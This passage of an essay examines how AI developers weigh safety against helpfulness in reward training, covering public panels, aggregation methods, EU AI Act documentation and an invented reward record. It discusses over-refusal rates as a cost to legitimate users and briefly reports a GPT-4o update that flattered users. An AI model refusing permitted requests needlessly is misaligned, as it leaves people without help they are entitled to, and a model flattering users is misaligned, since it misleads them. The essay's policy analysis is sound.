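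Customers and users could decide the trade-off themselves through adjustable settings. A toxicologist and a school need different assistants, and settings can serve both without averaging their preferences. OpenAI already leaves some choices to them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. This works well for profanity, tone or frank medical advice to an adult, where the user bears most of the consequences, but badly for weapons and stalking, where the person choosing the setting may intend harm.

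A representative sample of the public includes users, people who never use AI, and possible victims, and its members don't depend on the product's sales. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and governments. The proposal concerns the speed of AI development, but an assembly could also consider how much over-refusal to accept. The main practical objection is that people's answers depend heavily on the wording of the question, which the companies have chosen so far. A panel also can't reconvene each time a new reward model changes the reward scale, so it would have to decide on outcomes and let engineers convert them into weights. Representative samples also contain few of the people most at risk. Huang and colleagues note that those people are well placed to recognize harms, so a developer should recruit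 more of them than their share of the population.

Regulators can bind every company at once, so that a cautious developer doesn't lose customers to a reckless one. They can also make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, which would give developers their own reason to raise the safety weight. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. But a regulator can't sensibly prescribe the weight itself, because it becomes meaningless when the scores change. Political pressure is another risk. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has consulted on a policy statement about chatbots' answers. An agency that can penalize bias may also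 be able to penalize opinions it dislikes.

These roles can be combined. For example, a regulator could cap the rate of severe harm, and a public panel could decide how much over-refusal to accept below that cap.

### Separating facts from values

Many disagreements about a safety weight are disagreements about facts. Suppose 1,000 people ask how long a car tracker's battery lasts, and 20 of them are stalkers. For one in ten of the stalkers, the answer makes possible a stalking that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Refusing everyone then prevents two stalkings but needlessly refuses 980 people, or 490 for each stalking prevented.

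Experts should supply the figures of 20 and one in ten. They can also describe how stalking affects victims, including how long it usually lasts, how often it leads to violence, and how much it costs to move house. Whether preventing one case of stalking is worth 490 needless refusals is a value judgement, and police officers and security researchers have no special authority to make it.

Someone who would accept up to 300 refusals to prevent one stalking should want the model to answer if refusing would prevent only a tenth of the stalkings, because each one prevented would take 490 refusals. If better evidence shows that refusing would prevent half of them, that is ten stalkings at 98 refusals each, and the same person should want the model to refuse, although their values haven't changed.

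The interview's ratio of 30 to 1 combined a judgement of how bad a stalking is with a guess about how likely it is. The respondent was judging the act of helping a stalker, and so had to guess how often the help would lead to an actual stalking. If the guess was one in ten, the respondent considers an actual stalking as bad as 300 refusals. If experts later put the figure at one in 50, the penalty for helping should fall from 30 to 6. It is safer to ask people how bad the outcomes are and have experts estimate the probabilities.

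OpenAI's internal review in 2025 handled factual questions, such as whether a model can reliably infer a user's intent, together with judgements, such as whether to reject a proposal on principle. If a company publishes its factual estimates separately, outsiders can accept them and still dispute its priorities. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) aims for a similar division of labour between the public's will and expert knowledge.

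Some choices remain hard to classify. For example, when experts disagree about whether a figure is one in ten or one in two, deciding how cautious to be is partly a value judgement.

### Combining different people's weights

Even a well-run panel won't agree on one number. Suppose one person gives safety and helpfulness equal weight, a ratio of 1 to 1, and another wants 9 to 1. There are several reasonable ways to split the difference:

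| Method | Calculation | Combined ratio | Refuse when the share of harmful users exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the normalized weights | Safety (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7, helpfulness 0.3 | 2.3 | 30% |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | √(1 × 9) | 3 | 25% |
| Average the ratios | (1 + 9)/2 | 5 | 17% |

The last column treats the ratio as the number of needless refusals that are as bad as one harmful answer. If a fifth of the people asking a question mean harm, the model should refuse under the last method and answer under the other two. The two people's views do not change from row to row.

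Averaging the ratios gives a result that depends on which way up the developer writes them. Written as helpfulness to safety, they become 1 and 1/9, and their average of 5/9 corresponds to a safety ratio of 1.8 instead of 5. Averaging normalized weights avoids this problem, but the result depends on the units. If a change of scale makes both ratios ten times as large, the method gives the equivalent of 1.9 on the old scale instead of 2.3. The geometric mean is unaffected by either change, which is a good reason to prefer it to the other two methods, but it fails if anyone answers "zero" or "no number of refusals would be enough".

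Exaggeration is another problem. Suppose five people give honest ratios of 1, 1, 3, 9 and 9, and then one of those who want 9 writes 1,000 to pull the result upwards:

| Method | Honest answers | With one exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| Average the normalized weights | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Geometric mean | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Average the ratios | 4.6 | 202.8 |
| Median | 3 | 3 |

The median doesn't move. It also has a simple democratic justification: if everyone accepts the same estimate of how many users mean harm, the model will answer a request exactly when most of the panel would want it to. But the median ignores how strongly the minority feels, which is a serious omission if the two people who want 9 are the ones most likely to be stalked.

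Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that developers should use it to decide who gives input, what kind of feedback to collect and how to combine it. Developers who train on human preferences already have a rule for combining them, even if they didn't choose it deliberately. If 60% of annotators slightly prefer an answer and 40% strongly prefer a refusal, a Bradley-Terry reward model scores the answer about 0.4 points higher. The gap would be the same if the 60% felt strongly and the 40% only slightly, because each comparison records only which response someone picked.

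A later survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), describes conditions under which alignment methods provably violate desirable properties of a fair voting rule. It also warns that classical social choice theory alone misses distinctive features of alignment. The theory is hard to apply to a reward partly because voters usually choose among known options, while a weight is later used to rank responses that nobody on the panel has seen.

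The scoring rule in CoVal shows how much a small technical choice can matter. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average therefore contributes 5 × 2 = 10 points, the same as one that a single participant wrote and rated at 10. If half of the raters give a criterion 10 and the other half −10, it contributes nothing, the same as a criterion nobody cares about. Hitzig and colleagues say there is no single correct way to combine preferences, and suggest reporting how the results change under other weightings or for different groups.

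A developer that consults the public should choose how to combine the answers before seeing them. Otherwise, if the answers were ratios of 1 and 9, it could pick any ratio from 1.8 (their harmonic mean) to 5 (their arithmetic mean) and truthfully call it the panel's average.

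## The EU AI Act and published training reports: how to document weights

A developer can promise to choose a rule for combining the panel's answers before seeing them, but outsiders can check that promise only if the developer wrote the rule down at the time. The same is true of every other choice behind a weight. The European Union's AI Act already requires most companies that sell general-purpose models there to keep records of how they trained them, and those records should arguably include the weights given to safety and helpfulness.

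### What the law asks for

Article 53 of the Act requires these companies to write technical documentation for each model and keep it up to date. *Annex XI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents, which include the training methods, the key design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, what the developer optimized the model for, and, where applicable, "the relevance of the different parameters". For models with "systemic risk", the documentation must also describe in detail any adaptations, "including alignment and fine-tuning". Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, notes that training with more than 10²⁵ calculations is enough to put a model in this group.

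According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Enforcement for models already on the market starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It did not change Article 53 or Annex XI, but it gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, stronger powers over most products that a company builds on its own model. Officials can inspect the company's premises, examine its records and ask its staff for explanations. The Commission can amend Annex XI to keep up with technology, so it could add reward weights to the list without a new law, unless Parliament or the Council objected.

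The public has no right to see this documentation. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, companies provide it on request to the AI Office and national authorities, which must protect trade secrets. Businesses that build on the model get separate documentation about its capabilities and limitations. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's parameters, but these don't reveal the reward weights used in training.

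### The Code of Practice

Most large developers follow a voluntary code that the European Commission accepts as a way to comply with the AI Act. The Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply another way.

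The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a documentation form. It recommends 400 words on the training process, including what the model is designed to optimize for, and 200 words on how and why the company made its key design choices. Both answers are for the authorities only. The form's sample answer names the optimization algorithm and the number of passes over the data, and says that training on human preferences will "align the model with human values", but it includes no safety score or weights.

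For models with systemic risk, the Code's safety chapter also calls for a Model Report, which developers normally send to the AI Office unredacted by the time the model goes on sale. According to the text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the report must explain how the model should "prioritise different kinds of principles and instructions" and why the remaining risks are acceptable.

### Does the duty cover weights?

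The EU AI Act plausibly requires developers to document the weight between safety and helpfulness. The developer's software optimizes a composite reward, so a description of that reward is incomplete without the balance between its parts. The weight is also a key design choice if changing it changes the model's behaviour, as it did when Anthropic trained a model on the public's constitution.

The word "parameters" gives some further support. It usually means a network's internal numbers, but nobody could explain the relevance of billions of those one by one, so it makes more sense to read the phrase as also covering the training settings.

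The Act never mentions rewards and requires information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". A company that wrote "we trained the model to balance helpfulness and safety" would give about as much detail as the form's sample answer, and could reasonably think it had complied. The AI Office would probably have to ask for the reward weights, which the Code allows if the Office needs them for its work.

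The case is strongest for models with systemic risk, because their documentation must describe alignment in detail. Chan argues that the Code requires developers to explain how a model should handle conflicts between principles if those conflicts significantly affect systemic risk, because the AI Office can't otherwise judge whether the safeguards are adequate. The same reasoning applies to a weight that determines how much detail the model gives about nerve agents. It probably doesn't apply to the question about the car tracker's battery, because stalking seriously harms individuals but isn't a systemic risk under the Act.

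### What a published formula lets readers check

Research papers often give the numbers that company documents leave out. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, trained a small model to act as a therapist with simulated patients. A second language model scored each conversation on nine skills from a standard rating scale for cognitive behavioural therapy, and flagged four kinds of unsafe behaviour. The reward was

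R = (sum of the nine skill scores, each divided by 6) − 0.1 × (number of safety flags)

Each skill is originally scored from 0 to 6, and each step up adds 0.17 points to the reward. Together, the skills can add as many as 9 points, while the four flags can subtract only 0.4. A therapist that ignores a patient's suicidal crisis but scores one step higher on setting homework therefore gets a higher reward than one that handles the crisis.

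Few clinicians would accept that trade, but the penalty still helped. The trained model's violation rate averaged 0.13 across the four categories, compared with 0.38 before training and 0.43 when the researchers removed the penalty. Conversations with the same patient may have differed so little in skill that 0.1 was often enough to decide which scored higher. Handling a crisis well may also have raised some of the skill scores.

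In an appendix, the researchers explain why they chose 0.1 and test alternatives. Because they published the formula and the scales, an outsider can see that advising on medication lowers the score by as much as ignoring abuse, and can argue that it shouldn't. The formula can't show whether the trade-off between skill and safety is acceptable. Clinicians rated conversations, and one helped define the four safety categories, but neither task required them to decide how much skill should make up for a missed crisis.

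The accuracy of the flags also matters, and the weight of 0.1 alone doesn't show it. On average, the automated judge caught 90% of violations and had an F1 score of 0.55. If we treat these averages as coming from a single category, they imply that only about 40% of its flags were right.

*When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, which trains models that handle images and text, also documents a trade-off well, though it isn't the one in the reward. Its system, SAFE-PRO, decides at each step of its reasoning whether to stop and ask the user a question:

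ask if 0.5 × uncertainty + 0.5 × risk ≥ 0.65

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The paper explains how the researchers scaled the uncertainty score on held-out data, and it compares the formula with versions that use only one of the two scores. A reader can therefore work out that a step with a risk of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.2 totals 0.55, so the model carries on without asking. This is the dangerous case, because the model is confident and probably wrong. With weights of 0.2 on uncertainty and 0.8 on risk, the total would be 0.76 and the model would ask. Readers couldn't do this calculation from the paper's summary of its reward, which states only that safety "dominates" efficiency.

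Even a complete list of weights can leave out an important trade-off. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains reasoning models with a four-part safety reward and rewards for mathematics, coding and other tasks. When the two sets of rewards conflict, the software removes the part of the safety update that would make reasoning worse. It doesn't remove the part of the reasoning update that would make safety worse, although it gives priority to reasoning examples that conflict less with safety. This difference in treatment applies whatever the weights in the safety reward.

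The weights in *SAVeR²* also help choose the training prompts. Sun and colleagues define a prompt's difficulty as 1 minus the model's average reward on it, discard the easy prompts, and favour those near a target difficulty. A higher weight on usefulness would change which prompts the model trains on as well as which answers it learns to prefer. Difficulty also depends on how the total reward is scaled. If the four scores ran from 0 to 1 and each had a weight of 1, a prompt the model handled perfectly would have a difficulty of −3. Another team would need to know the scaling before it could reuse the weights.

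### Priorities in words

Companies say more about how they want their models to behave than about how they reward them in training. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command and explains its principles with examples and exceptions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes broad aims at length, such as being ethical. These documents are easier to understand than a formula, and people can object to them without knowing anything about reward models.

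They don't say how much of one aim the company will give up for another. A ranking can settle a direct conflict, such as a user asking for something that the company forbids. But when a question has a 3% chance of coming from a stalker, a rule against helping stalkers doesn't tell the model whether to answer. The ranking also can't cover every case. Chan counts more than 30 principles in the Model Spec and more than 800 possible conflicts between pairs of them. (Thirty principles make only 435 pairs, so the higher figure requires about 41 principles, or counts each pair twice.)

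A reader also can't tell whether the training followed the document. For example, the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, partly fill this gap with test results. For example, Anthropic's results for Sonnet 5 show that the model refuses more malicious requests but also more legitimate ones. Readers can't tell from the results whether Anthropic chose that trade-off or it was a side effect of training.

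### Keeping a record over time

A system card describes a model at the time of its release, but weights often change between releases. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert et al., 2022) proposes a format for tracking such changes. A Reward Report records what a system is optimizing for, along with the design choices and assumptions behind it. The developer updates the report when the system changes or an assumption proves wrong.

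A dated list of changes suits rewards with many terms. When a developer adds a term, the report should show the old formula, the new one, the reason for the change and the side effects the developer expects. Reviewers can then search the list for the cause of the next surprising behaviour. They can also see whether the developer tried to predict side effects, even if the predictions were wrong.

Signatories must keep old versions of the form for ten years after a model goes on the market, and updated Model Reports must include a changelog explaining what changed and why. A developer could add a Reward Report to these files under the EU's current rules.

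### Objections to disclosure

Attackers would learn almost nothing from a published safety weight alone. A weight of 30, for example, doesn't reveal which answers the safety model fails to catch. A list of the safety model's known mistakes would be very useful to them, and so would violation rates for narrow topics, which show where the safeguards are weakest. Developers should keep those details from the public. The Code lets companies remove anything from their public summaries that would make safeguards less effective.

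Companies also want to protect their commercial secrets, and the Code lets them withhold sensitive commercial information. A full training recipe is valuable, but a rival couldn't do much with the weights without the reward models and data. A company that says its weights are meaningless without their scales can't easily claim that publishing the weights would give away its advantage.

Companies may also object, though they are less likely to say so in public, that a written exchange rate looks bad. "We accept one more answer to a stalker if it spares more than 30 women a refusal" would make a terrible headline, and a victim's lawyer could quote it in court. Companies therefore have a reason to tune the weight by trial and error and never write down what it implies. But the trade is the same whether or not anyone records it, and a company that has thought about the number can better defend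 it. A regulator could help by treating an honest record as evidence of care.

The best objection to publishing weights is that they can mislead readers who don't know the scales of the rewards being weighted. Developers could instead publish how many needless refusals they accepted for each unsafe answer they prevented. People can understand that figure without a formula, and outsiders can test the released model for the behaviour it describes.

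Behavioural rates depend on the test prompts. A developer could choose prompts on which its model does well, or train on very similar ones. An independent auditor should therefore choose some of the prompts and keep them secret.

Auditors could also see the full record, including the parts that might help attackers or rivals. They could check that the weight in the document matches the one in the training code, which nobody outside the company can do from published results. In many cases, the Code already expects outside evaluators with no financial or management ties to the developer to test models with systemic risk, but checking the reward would be an additional task.

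If only auditors see the record, though, the public can't dispute the trade-off, and an auditor has no more authority than an engineer to decide how many refusals are acceptable to prevent one case of stalking. It makes sense for developers to publish the value judgements and the resulting behaviour, and give the technical details only to auditors and regulators.

### A record for an invented model

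The record below follows that division. It uses the endpoints and the weight of 30 from the swing-weighting interview, and all its figures are invented.

| Item | Entry | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | R = h + 30s, minus a drift penalty. Any help with mass-casualty weapons gets −100 | Public |
| Helpfulness, h | 0: refuses to discuss trackers with a woman who fears one is in her car. 1: explains how to search and where to get help | Public |
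| Safety, s | 0: explains to a stalker how to hide a tracker. 1: gives him nothing he can use | Public |
| Ranges in training | h: 0.1 to 1, standard deviation 0.20. s: 0.3 to 1, standard deviation 0.02 | Auditors |
| Normalization | Fixed conversion from reward-model scores, based on 5,000 responses rated by people. No rescaling of either score during training | Auditors |
| Prompt mix | One forbidden request for every ten permitted ones, as in real use | Auditors |
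| Known errors | Safety model misses 12% of unsafe answers written as fiction | Auditors |
| Source of the weight | Trade-off questions to 60 people, 40 of them from an outside panel. Median 30, middle half from 20 to 60. Rule for combining answers fixed in advance | Public |
| Approval | Safety policy committee, 12 May 2026, by six votes to one. The dissenter wanted 60 | Public |
| Alternatives tested | Safety weights of 20 and 60, two training runs each | Public |
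| Unsafe answers to forbidden requests | 0.9% at a weight of 20, 0.7% at 30, 0.5% at 60 | Public |
| Needless refusals of permitted requests | 2.1% at a weight of 20, 2.6% at 30, 3.5% at 60 | Public |
| Review | Every six months, and after a new reward term, a new reward model, a serious incident, an unsafe rate above 1%, or a large change in the share of forbidden requests | Public |

The ranges show how much each score influences training. After weighting, the safety score has a standard deviation of 0.6, three times that of the helpfulness score, so it influences training more even though the raw safety scores barely vary.

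The test results give the behavioural exchange rate, which is the number of needless refusals added for each unsafe answer prevented. For every 100,000 forbidden requests and the million permitted ones that come with them, raising the weight from 20 to 30 prevents 200 unsafe answers and adds 5,000 needless refusals, a rate of 25. Raising it from 30 to 60 prevents another 200 unsafe answers and adds 9,000 needless refusals, a rate of 45. The median respondent would accept up to 30 refusals for each unsafe answer prevented, so only the first increase is worthwhile.

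Auditors can also use these figures to check the training. If training works as intended, and each failure lowers the score from 1 to 0, the exchange rate between two models should fall roughly between their weights. Here, the rate of 25 lies between the weights of 20 and 30, and the rate of 45 lies between the weights of 30 and 60. If the second rate had been 150, the auditors should suspect that the safety model was flagging harmless answers, or that the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

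The calculation depends on the share of requests that are forbidden. If forbidden requests became half as common in real use, raising the weight from 20 to 30 would add about 50 refusals for each unsafe answer prevented. That is more than the median respondent would accept, so the developer would need to review the weight even though the formula, the model and people's values had not changed.
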